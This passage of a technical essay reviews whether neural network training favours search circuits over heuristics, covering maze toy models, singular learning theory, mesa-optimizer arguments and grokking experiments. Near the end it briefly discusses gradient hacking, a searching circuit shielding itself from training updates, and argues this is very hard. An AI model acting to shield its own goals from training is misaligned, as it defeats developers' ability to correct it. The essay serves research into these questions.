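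| 2,000 | 67% | 89% | 100% |

The exit rule fits neither description. The network needs nothing extra to apply the rule to more mazes where it works, but more mazes also mean more junctions where it fails. The network has to store exceptions or use another circuit at those junctions, and the assumption that the circuits agree on the training data no longer holds.

### Circuits that succeed on different inputs

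Suppose the path search favours the correct turn at every junction, while the exit rule does so at only 90% of them. Let κ = 2, and let each unit of strength add 0.01 to the loss for the rule and 0.02 for the search. If the two circuits agreed everywhere, the rule would take over because each unit of its strength adds less to the loss, but the result changes when they disagree.

At the minimum, the push from the cross-entropy on each circuit equals that circuit's penalty per unit. If the rule adds nothing at the hard junctions, its push comes only from the easy ones, so 0.9 times the residual error there must equal 0.01, which makes that error 1.1%. The search gets the same push of 0.01 from the easy junctions, so the other 0.01 of its 0.02 must come from the hard ones, where the residual error must be 10%. An error of 10% corresponds to a logit difference of 2.2, all of it from the search.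 The 1.1% error at the easy junctions corresponds to a difference of 4.5, of which the search supplies 2.2 and the rule the remaining 2.3.

| What the rule does at hard junctions | Strength of the search | Strength of the rule | Correct at easy junctions | Correct at hard junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the correct turn | 0 | 4.6 | 99% | 99% |
| Adds nothing | 2.2 | 2.3 | 99% | 90% |
| Favours the wrong turn | 3.5 | 0.6 | 98% | 95% |

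The last two columns give the probability of the correct turn. A minority of hard junctions is enough to maintain the search circuit, although it needs more resources than the rule, and the search then contributes at easy junctions too. If the rule favors the wrong turn at hard junctions, the search supplies most of the logit at all junctions. With κ = 2 the total loss has a single minimum, so a head start for the rule can only delay these outcomes.

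The search can win only if hard junctions are common enough. If the rule adds nothing at hard junctions, they must make up more than 2% of all junctions. Otherwise, even when the model only guesses at them, they create too little gradient to overcome the search's disadvantage relative to the rule, and the rule takes over with the hard junctions unsolved.

The network might also learn a gate, a circuit that detects the kind of junction and switches off one of the other circuits. If a gate switches off a misleading rule at the hard junctions, the network moves from the bottom row of the table to the middle one, and the total loss falls from 0.096 to 0.087. The gate therefore lowers the loss if its parameters add less than about 0.009 to the penalty.

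A gate that also switched off the search at easy junctions would raise the total loss to 0.105. Weight decay penalises parameters, not computation, so running the search at easy junctions adds nothing to the penalty. Weight decay therefore favours switching off a misleading rule but not a redundant search. A learned gate can also fail if it detects hard junctions by a feature that merely accompanied them in training, because the rule will then determine the output at any hard junction without that feature.

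A language model needs complementary circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect these to differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Efficiency is also harder to define here, because no single circuit fits the training data. Circuits also compete for limited space in the network's activations, which a penalty on parameter norm does not capture.

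### The Bayesian account

Without weight decay, the toy model doesn't favour one circuit over another when they agree. Yet researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent has some other built-in tendency to favour generalising circuits. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, suggests what that tendency might be.

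Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of a network's parameters and updates this distribution, called the posterior, as data arrive. A type of solution can have a high total probability because it fits the data well or because many parameter settings implement it. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how plentiful those settings are. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup> as ε approaches zero, so a smaller λ means more settings that work almost equally well.

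In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically, as Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, explained to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) compares two losses. For *w*², which has one parameter, λ is 1/2. For *a*²*b*², which is the loss of a two-part circuit whose ideal strength is zero, λ is also 1/2 despite the second parameter, because the loss stays at zero when either parameter is zero, whatever the value of the other. Unused parts of a network therefore add less to λ than their number of parameters suggests.

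With *n* training examples and an average loss of *L*, the posterior weight of a solution is roughly e<sup>−*F*</sup>, where the free energy is

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*

If two solutions have the same loss, the odds in favour of the simpler one are about *n* raised to the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are a million to one. *Patterning* (2026) therefore treats λ as the deciding factor between algorithms of equal loss.

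If the losses differ, the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose λ is 5 for the exit rule and 15 for the path search, and the rule's loss is 0.05 higher per example. At 1,000 examples, the rule's higher loss adds 50 to its free energy relative to the search, but its lower λ subtracts 69, so the posterior strongly favours the rule. At 2,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 76, and the posterior strongly favours the search. The switch happens at about 1,460 examples. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) describes the same competition between loss and complexity, and warns that smaller terms, omitted here, can also affect the result.

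Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested such a switch in a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions arrange the inputs as corners of a polygon. A pentagon, which leaves one input out, has a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon has a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The theory predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and samples from the posterior showed the switch between 600 and 700.

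### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts favour a generalising solution over memorisation once there is enough data, because memorising answers requires a larger parameter norm and constrains more parameters. But efficiency depends on the size of the parameters, while λ depends on how precisely they must be set. A circuit with large weights that don't need to be precise would do well in the Bayesian account and badly under weight decay. The reverse would be true of a circuit with small but finely tuned weights.

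Suppose the toy model has two circuits with two factors each, and the training data fix only the total strength, *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>. This is a single constraint on four parameters, so λ is 1/2 however a given non-zero total is divided between the circuits. The two main terms of the free energy are therefore the same for every division, whereas weight decay would give the whole total to the more efficient circuit. The Bayesian counterpart of weight decay is a prior (a starting distribution) that favours small parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) notes that the prior enters only the smaller terms of the formula.

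The posterior also gives probabilities for whole networks, not each circuit's share of a logit. A posterior weight of 99% on the search solution means that 99 in 100 networks drawn from the posterior would use the search. A network in which the search and the rule share the output counts as another solution, with its own loss and λ. So even when the posterior concentrates on one solution, that solution may be one in which both circuits contribute to the output.

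Experiments on grokking have not yet separated the two accounts. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) trained two-layer networks with hidden units that square their input on modular addition. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated λ rose to a peak, then declined while test accuracy climbed and training accuracy barely changed. This fits a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one. But the runs included a little weight decay, so a move to a more efficient circuit could also explain the result.

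Cullen and colleagues' formulas do not establish which solution has the higher λ either. For addition modulo *p* with *K* hidden units, λ is at most *pK*/2 for a memorising solution with a frozen first layer. The general solution has a reference value of *K*(3*p* − 1)/2, almost three times that bound, but they caution that trained networks may fall below it. The evidence that memorisation has the higher λ therefore comes from the measured curves.

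Levine considers it a central open question whether gradient descent follows the posterior at all. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training of their small network also moved between polygons, with λ rising as the loss fell. But they never saw training switch from pentagon to hexagon, a transition they had confirmed in the posterior. They point out that two solutions may be too far apart, or separated by too high a loss barrier, for gradient descent to get from one to the other.

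*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that gradient descent with added random noise drifts towards more degenerate solutions, roughly those where more parameters can vary freely, and that this drift becomes very strong near them. The result requires real-analytic functions, a class of smooth functions that excludes ReLU networks.

Elliott and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the maze example. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) dropped sharply and the estimated λ jumped.

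The Bayesian account predicts this order when a more complex policy fits better, but the same order would appear if the corner rule simply grew faster. The final policy may be another heuristic, since an agent can go straight to the cheese without comparing routes. Regret and λ describe the policy as a whole, so they cannot show whether a corner-seeking circuit shrank or a stronger cheese-seeking circuit outweighed it.

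## Arguments about whether training favours search over heuristics

How much training amplifies a circuit depends on its efficiency, its starting strength, its reach (the share of training examples on which it helps) and its complementarity (the degree to which it succeeds where other circuits fail). The debate over whether gradient descent favours search has taken place mostly in essays and their comments, usually without these terms, but each argument implies that search does well or badly on at least one of these four factors.

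### Search as a compressed policy

In their compression argument, Hubinger and colleagues claim that training should favour search on tasks that require a complicated policy. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can produce a complicated policy from a short description because the network stores a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. In their example, a network has to find its way through one long maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a general path-finding procedure is short, so a network trained on this single maze might end up able to solve all mazes.

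If a shorter description also means a smaller parameter norm, this is a claim about efficiency. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes that link. He thinks large networks generalise because gradient descent finds solutions with a low norm, which needn't have a short description. In the comments on John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics suggesting that a low norm and a short description are roughly equivalent. A network that computes fewer and smaller independent features sits in a broader basin, a region of parameter settings with almost equally low loss. He expected a penalty on large weights to favour such networks, because it discourages parts of the network from exchanging much information, but he had not yet formalised this step. Vendrov said he would change his mind if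 the equivalence held.

They also disagreed about what compression experiments show. Vendrov argued that if networks contained short programs, researchers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10 to 100. He said that in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Bushnaq replied that a network in which half the directions are free to vary already has a very broad basin. The free directions also needn't line up with individual parameters, so researchers may be unable to delete them.

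Neither of them compares the norm of a search with the norm of the heuristics it would replace, which is what the argument needs. Heuristics can have short descriptions too. "Head towards the exit" is shorter than any path-finding procedure, and it loses that advantage only when the network has to store many exceptions. The compression argument is therefore much stronger against a long list of memorised turns than against a simple rule that usually works. In the same comments, Daniel Murfet raised the Bayesian version of the question, whether there is a general principle by which general-purpose search comes to dominate the posterior, but left it open.

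### Diverse environments

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search becomes more valuable as the environment becomes more varied. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options, so choosing one route out of 16 takes four bits. Suppose that training can supply *P* bits in total. It spends *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that supplies *x* bits whenever the network runs, and uses the rest to tune the network's behaviour directly. If there are *N* kinds of situation and each needs its own policy, the total for each situation is

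(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Training has to divide its tuning among all *N* situations, but the search can work on whichever one comes up. As an illustration, let *P* be 10,000 and let *f*(*x*) = *x*². The best division is then:

| Kinds of situation | Bits from tuning, per situation | Bits from search, per situation | Search's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 40% |
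| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The model includes the assumption that a search circuit helps in every situation, while each piece of tuning helps in only one. This excludes heuristics that help in more than one situation. An exit rule that works at 90% of junctions works as well in the thousandth maze as in the first, so it doesn't need more tuning as *N* grows. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call many of the simplifying assumptions questionable. They also thought that tuned heuristics suited many machine learning models of 2019 better than search did, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

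They also argue that a search could start out stronger because some of its parts would already exist. A network that predicts human behaviour must reason about people who plan, and it could reuse the same machinery to make its own plans. This would apply particularly to language models, since humans wrote most of their training text. However, a predictor of plans might itself consist of heuristics.

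### General-purpose search

Wentworth thinks many people doubt the compression argument because they picture search as "babble and prune", generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones, which is very slow when there are many possible plans. He defines general-purpose search more broadly, as any process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. For example, someone who needs groceries looks for a gap in a busy calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be, without listing every possible trip.

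Wentworth adds two points to the compression argument for amplification. First, a network can generate heuristics by a general method. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and the length of that line indicates which corridors to try first. Dropping constraints works in many other problems too, so a network could store this one method instead of a separate heuristic for each problem. Second, search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can be split into a route to Sacramento and a route from there to Seattle, and one procedure can find both if it accepts any start and destination. Wentworth therefore expects training to favour a retargetable search, meaning one that takes its goal as an input and would plan equally well for a different goal.

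Both points concern how widely a circuit applies as well as how efficient it is. If every subproblem uses the same parameters, every subproblem also helps to train them, and in the simulations of Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen the most widely shared pathway came to dominate. But Wentworth also observes that heuristics tend to depend on the environment rather than the goal. Straight-line distance helps in finding a route to any destination, so a heuristic that uses it also applies widely, and it has fewer parts to build than a search.

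Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that situations often arise for which nobody could have memorised an answer, and that developers create a similar pressure when they train a model without repeating examples. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this point. It is a good reason to expect training to favour circuits that generalise, but a weaker reason to expect search in particular, because a broad heuristic can also be right in situations that are new to the network.

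The argument about generating heuristics led Vendrov to expect something like A*, a path-finding algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. A transformer passes each input through its layers once, so within a single pass it would need a second copy of the search to solve a subproblem.

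### Circuits that help on more examples

Pope (2022) argues in *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits* that general circuits gradually replace narrow ones during training. He reasons that each example strengthens the circuits that help to predict it, so a circuit that helps on many examples is reinforced more often. Updates from other examples meanwhile erode narrow circuits, much as a network that trains on a new task can forget an old one. By "general" he means only that a circuit gives correct answers on many training examples. In his illustration, an attention head that stores two memorised answers gets twice the reinforcement of a head that stores one, though both are useless on new inputs. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose a related mechanism for language models, in which gradients that examples share lead to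 solutions that generalise.

The premise that a circuit gains from helping on more examples fits the mathematics, because the push on a circuit is an average over the training examples. How much this favours search depends on the competing circuit. With 1,000 examples, a circuit that memorises one of them gets a thousandth of the push on a search that helps on all of them. An exit rule that is right at 90% of junctions and wrong at 10% gets 80% of the search's push while the network's choices are still random. If both circuits have two factors, the search grows about 18-fold in the time the rule takes to grow tenfold. A rule that started a hundred times stronger than the search would then still be more than 50 times stronger. Helping on more examples is therefore a strong reason to expect a search to beat memorisation, but a weak reason to expect it to beat a good heuristic.

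Pope used his hypothesis to explain grokking as a series of mergers, in which narrow circuits combine into broader ones until a single circuit computes the whole function. Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the work on circuit efficiency, gave a different explanation in the comments. In his account, memorisation needs many parameters and only one example reinforces each stored answer, so a memorising network might reach only 95% confidence. Training then drifts until it finds the general solution, and confidence in that solution rises quickly. Shah thought that narrow circuits probably do merge in most networks, which would explain why their loss usually falls smoothly. He suspected that grokking happens only when there is nothing useful between memorisation and the complete algorithm. He added that both accounts can explain why weight decay helps, which Pope had counted as evidence for his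 own.

To test his account, Shah proposed raising the learning rate (the step size) once training has found the general solution. If that solution then only has to gain confidence, the higher rate should speed up grokking. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, tried this on modular addition and found that a rate five or ten times higher helped. When he trained networks to combine permutations, a higher rate never helped. On modular division, a fivefold rate worked very well from the start of training but destroyed the network's progress if he introduced it once grokking had begun. Shah accepted that the results counted against his account, but they didn't confirm Pope's, since Pope thought a speed-up would be compatible with both.

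Shah's distinction matters for search whichever account of grokking is right. If a network can turn heuristics into a search by small, useful steps, reach helps at each step, but if the search has to appear almost whole, reach helps only once it has appeared.

Another objection in the comments was that removing a shallow circuit that still produces correct answers raises the loss before a general circuit can make up for it. The objector compared this to metals, most of which never turn into one giant crystal, even over geological time and even where that state has lower energy, because the atoms first have to cross an energy barrier. One reply was that a large network can hold both circuits and gradually shift the output from one to the other. The objector answered that this only prunes a network that already contains both.

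Both arguments are right, but about different stages. If two circuits already agree on the training examples, shifting strength from one to the other leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, so the loss creates no barrier to the shift, although weight decay can still eliminate a weak new circuit with three or more parts. The objection applies to a network that would have to dismantle its heuristics and build a search from the same parameters, so it bears more on whether a search forms than on whether training amplifies an existing one.

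### Does search waste a fixed budget?

Vendrov argues that the compression argument leaves out how much computation a search uses. Description length measures only the length of a program. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is hopelessly slow. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is valuable. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size. Vendrov's example has 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation or memory used for search is unavailable for a better policy, so he expects training to produce something closer to a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

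Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that a penalty on running time would disfavour mesa-optimizers. But ordinary training doesn't impose one, since a network runs all its layers whether or not a search uses them. A search is therefore at a disadvantage only if it displaces another useful circuit from the layers or from the limited space in the network's activations. That disadvantage could be small in a large network with room to spare.

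The number of serial steps is a harder limit, because a search in which each step depends on the last needs enough layers to carry them out in order. A model can avoid this limit by writing the steps down. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) gives explicit weights for a transformer that receives the record of a search so far and chooses the next state exactly as a given search algorithm would. The number of layers stays constant however long the search runs, but the network's width must grow in proportion to the number of steps and the number of branches at each state. With 50 steps and four branches, for example, it must represent up to 201 states. The construction proves that such a transformer can exist, but not that gradient descent would find it. Vendrov's argument is still weaker when applied to models that reason over many outputs, because his budget applies to a single pass.

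Vendrov lists several exceptions to his argument. It doesn't cover control, in which a system compares its present state with a target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. It also fails in domains with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where a preference for simplicity could favour search. Evolution is another exception, because a genome has room for only a short description of a brain, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

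Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates many candidates before it returns the best. He estimates that A* and gradient descent typically evaluate millions, while a person solving a problem considers perhaps a few dozen, so he would call human problem-solving "not very search-like". Wentworth replied that evaluating every option is merely brute force, and that the arguments for mesa-optimizers are about general problem-solving, however few candidates it considers. Vendrov objected that this broader meaning would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations without comparing any candidates.

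Both arguments could be right about what training produces. A circuit that compares just two routes still counts as an optimizing circuit, unlike Gauss–Jordan elimination. The budget argument counts heavily against a circuit that traces every route in a large maze, but much less against one that traces only the two routes a heuristic suggests.

### Training picks the low-hanging fruit

Training might never build a search circuit, even if the finished circuit would outperform the heuristics. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) argues that gradient descent follows whatever lowers the loss now, and that refining an existing strategy is usually easier than replacing it. Suppose a network could learn either two circuits of ten parameters each, both useful on their own, or one circuit of twenty parameters that is useless until complete. If each parameter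 had an even chance of being right, finding the two small circuits by guessing would take about 2,000 attempts, or 1,000 each, while finding the large one would take about a million. Gradient descent is not random guessing, so the comparison applies only to the extent that an unfinished circuit gets no useful gradient.

In the maze network, a dead-end detector improves the exit rule immediately, while a route generator does not help without an evaluator. The argument is therefore mainly about starting strength. If it is right, networks will consist of many shallow circuits working in parallel, and a network will learn both solutions to a task when the two are similarly complex.

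The essay's experiment tested the second prediction. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern that had the same label, so a network could use either to classify it. The network learned both features at similar speeds. The experimenters then shifted its parameters in a direction that disabled one circuit and preserved the other. The loss rose noticeably, so the circuits were less redundant than they had looked. A small calculation explains why. If each circuit assigns probability 1 to the correct label on 90% of images and equal probability to all ten labels on the rest, its loss alone is 0.23. If the two fail independently, both fail on only 1% of images, and their combined loss is 0.023. Training can therefore maintain two circuits that solve the same task, because each reduces the loss on images where the other fails.

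This is good evidence for sharing, but neither circuit searches, and the experimenters deliberately made the two solutions similar in complexity, which a search and an exit rule are not. The essay also concedes that the preference for shallow circuits may not last. Once a network has useful parallel circuits, a later circuit can work on their outputs, and repeating this could produce a long sequential algorithm. For example, a network with a dead-end detector and a distance estimator may need only a small, immediately useful comparison step to get a simple search. In that case, learning the easy circuits first would lead to search by way of heuristics.

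### Heuristics within a search, and search absorbed into prediction

One commenter on Vendrov's essay asked why the choice had to be between pure search and none. The commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search much more efficiently. In the maze network, the exit rule might choose which routes the path search traces. The two circuits would then stop competing for the same residual error and become parts of one circuit, each strengthening the gradient on the other.

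Training can also favour heuristics over search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes direct optimizers, which assess their options each time they act, from amortised ones, which learn a mapping from inputs to solutions. A network that keeps meeting similar problems could learn to predict the answers that a search would find, making the search unnecessary.

Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, found something close to this in a Sudoku solver that earlier researchers had designed to search. A neural network repeatedly deletes candidate digits from each cell. When it can't continue, the system guesses a digit, and it starts again if it reaches a contradiction. It gives only answers that pass an exact check. Komissarov added backtracking, a memory of failed grids and a learned choice of where to guess, and tested whether better search solved more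 puzzles.

| Task | Cells or points that the first pass settles | Effect of better search on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 Sudoku, 20 clues | 100% | None |
| 6×6 Sudoku, 14 clues | 99.8% | None |
| 9×9 Sudoku, 25 clues | 94–96% | None |
| Colouring a random graph of 40 points from nothing | 1.4% | About +3 percentage points |

In Sudoku, the network predicted almost the whole grid in its first pass. On the puzzles with 14 clues, better search cut the number of wrong grids the system produced internally from 74,864 to 50, but the system solved exactly the same puzzles. The training method helps to explain this. A Sudoku has one solution, so the training target for a fresh puzzle is the completed grid, and a network that fits this target perfectly needs no search. In graph colouring, search helped in all three training runs, by between 0.3 and 4.5 points. An uncoloured graph has many solutions,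 and because the colours are interchangeable, the network can't rule out any colour for any vertex before the first guess.

The experiment shows that prediction can leave an available search almost unused. It doesn't show gradient descent weakening a searching circuit, because programmers wrote the search loop and training could not remove it. Komissarov's paper is a single-author preprint for which AI agents designed the protocol, ran the experiments and drafted the text under his direction, so independent replication would be particularly useful.

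### Which of the two controls the output

When a heuristic feeds a search, the search makes the final choice but may do little of the selection. If there are 16 routes and the exit rule discards 14, the rule supplies three of the four bits of selection, and the search supplies the last by choosing between the remaining two. Giving the search a different goal would change the output only if the other remaining route served that goal better. Vendrov makes a similar point about a network that runs five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters and then acts. He wouldn't call it very search-like, because nearly all of the optimization went into setting up the starting point and the error signal.

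The heuristic's mistakes can also limit the search. Komissarov's system failed on 43 of the 180 puzzles with 14 clues, and each time the first pass had deleted a digit that the solution needed. The system never restores a deleted candidate, so more searching could not help. He then ran the same network on several copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, and kept every candidate that survived in any copy. With this change, the system solved all 180. The search has more control over the result when the heuristic only ranks options than when it eliminates them.

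If the predictor and the search instead add to the output separately, which one determines the output can depend on the input. Training inputs on which the predictor fails can sustain the search, as the hard junctions do in the maze network. But on inputs unlike any in training, the predictor may give a wrong answer a large logit, and because the two circuits' logits are added, this can outweigh the search's correct answer.

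A predictor that replaces a search can also behave in ways that reflect the search's objective, if it was trained on the search's choices. In ordinary supervised training, the predictor learns from the correct answers and not from the search. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, instead trains a network to imitate the results of its tree search. Vendrov doubts that this network searches when it runs alone, but he suspects that it might generalise badly in similar ways to the search it imitates.

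Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) gives a general reason to doubt that a searching circuit could protect its share by shielding itself from updates. Gradient descent calculates how every parameter affects the loss and updates all of them together, so any weight through which a circuit influences the output receives a gradient. If the circuit's behaviour raises the loss, training weakens both its internal workings and its connections to the rest of the network. The argument is informal, but it suggests that a search is much more likely to survive because it helps on examples that the heuristics get wrong than because it deliberately protects itself.

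## Grokking experiments: a general circuit displaces memorisation

Small arithmetic tasks provide the clearest case of one circuit displacing another. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy, on such tasks in 2022. In 2023, researchers showed experimentally that a general circuit grows well before the jump, and they attributed its success to weight decay. Researchers found the same circuit again in 2025 and 2026, but also showed that networks can grok without weight decay, so the 2023 explanation now looks like a special case.

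### Addition on a circle

Most of these experiments use modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers test it on the rest. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the general circuit that eventually replaces memorisation in a one-layer transformer. The circuit places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation.

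The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. Take 5 + 4, which leaves a remainder of 2. The first layer turns each number into the cosine and sine of an angle, with 360°/7 for each unit. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and 4 sits at 205.7°, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The middle layers multiply these values to get the cosine of the combined angle:

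cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22

A similar formula gives a sine of 0.97. The sine and cosine together determine the angle, 102.9°, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The output layer then gives each possible answer a logit equal to the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. That logit is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others.

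The network does the same calculation at several frequencies. At frequency 2, for example, each unit takes up twice the angle. It then adds the results:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

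The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because answers that lie close together at one frequency lie further apart at another. Using more than one frequency matters more with 113 possible answers, because at any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies.

### The circuit grows before test accuracy rises

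Nanda and colleagues trained this network on 30% of the pairs, with weight decay. It soon fitted the training pairs, but took about 10,000 epochs (full passes through the training data) to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the others. In the trained network, a weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

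Knowing the five frequencies made it possible to measure each circuit separately throughout training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only those frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the rest of the network fits those pairs.

| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
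|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle period, training and test loss showed no visible change for 8,000 epochs, while the general, trigonometric circuit gradually took over from memorisation on the training pairs. Test accuracy lagged because the two circuits agreed on training pairs but not on unseen ones, where the remaining memorisation pushed the output towards wrong answers. Test accuracy jumped when training removed the remaining memorisation, after the general circuit had already formed.

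This is amplification in the full sense, and the model's behaviour did not show it. But the method works only in retrospect. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say they could not predict when the jump would come. To use the same method on a circuit that performs search, researchers would first need to find a fully formed one and understand it equally well.

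### Testing the efficiency account

Varma and colleagues tested whether the trigonometric circuit wins because it produces larger logits from the same parameter norm. They also trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, but they needed networks that contained only one of the two circuits. To get memorising networks, they gave the training pairs random answers, which no general rule can produce, and assumed that memorisation accounted for the whole parameter norm. To get generalising networks, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric formula explained more than 95% of the size of the logits. They then varied the dataset size, weight decay and random starting weights.

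As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit, while the generalising networks did not. This confirmed the prediction, although the norm needed also depended heavily on the random starting weights, and at the extremes some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

Random answers are also harder to memorise than those of real addition, where a network can store one answer for both 5 + 4 and 4 + 5. If training covers 30% of the pairs, this saves about 15% of the entries. The number of entries still grows with the dataset, so the saving should make the trend less steep but not remove it.

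If efficiency decides which circuit wins, shrinking the dataset should let memorisation displace the general circuit. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs and then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the pairs outside it collapsed to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%, an effect they called ungrokking. The collapse occurred at almost exactly the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as their theory predicts if weight decay penalises both circuits in the same way. They also tried nine other tasks. Accuracy fell in many of them, often to nearly zero, and in most of them the dataset size at which it collapsed again did not depend on weight decay.

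Here the researchers only removed examples, whereas networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one. The trigonometric circuit still gave the correct answer to every remaining pair, but training dismantled it because a few memorised answers could produce the same logits with a smaller norm. A general circuit can therefore be displaced even when it is correct on all the training data.

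### When the two circuits are evenly matched

Varma and colleagues thought that training might settle on a mixture of the two circuits near the critical dataset size, where both are equally efficient. Their theory allowed this but did not require it. They trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, meaning test accuracy had risen late but only to a middling level.

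Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million epochs before its parameter norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the general circuit, and they guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training. The experiment is good evidence that two circuits can share the output for a very long time, but weak evidence that they can do so permanently.

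Varma and colleagues warn that their measures of each circuit's strength are biased when both are present. They credited the trigonometric circuit with every part of the logits that fits its formula, and the memorising circuit with the rest, because nobody knows the algorithm by which these networks memorise. On the training pairs, both circuits raise the correct logit, so some of the memorising circuit's contribution is credited to the trigonometric circuit. In one randomly chosen run, the trigonometric logit overtook the memorising one at about step 1,500, and the test loss began to fall at step 3,500. Given the bias, the true crossover probably came later than step 1,500.

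They also call the concept of a critical dataset size oversimplified. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that already contained the general circuit kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. An established circuit could thus survive on less data than a new one needed to displace memorisation. At small dataset sizes, networks that started with the general circuit also reached a lower training loss than those with random starts. The networks with random starts had therefore not found the best solution available, so their final mixture of circuits depended on their history as well as on efficiency.

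### A few neurons take over

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found a similar takeover in a different task and traced it to individual neurons. In their task, sparse parity, each input is a list of 40 values, each 1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of three of them, and the network must learn which three. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples. They found the neurons that mattered by deleting those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same.

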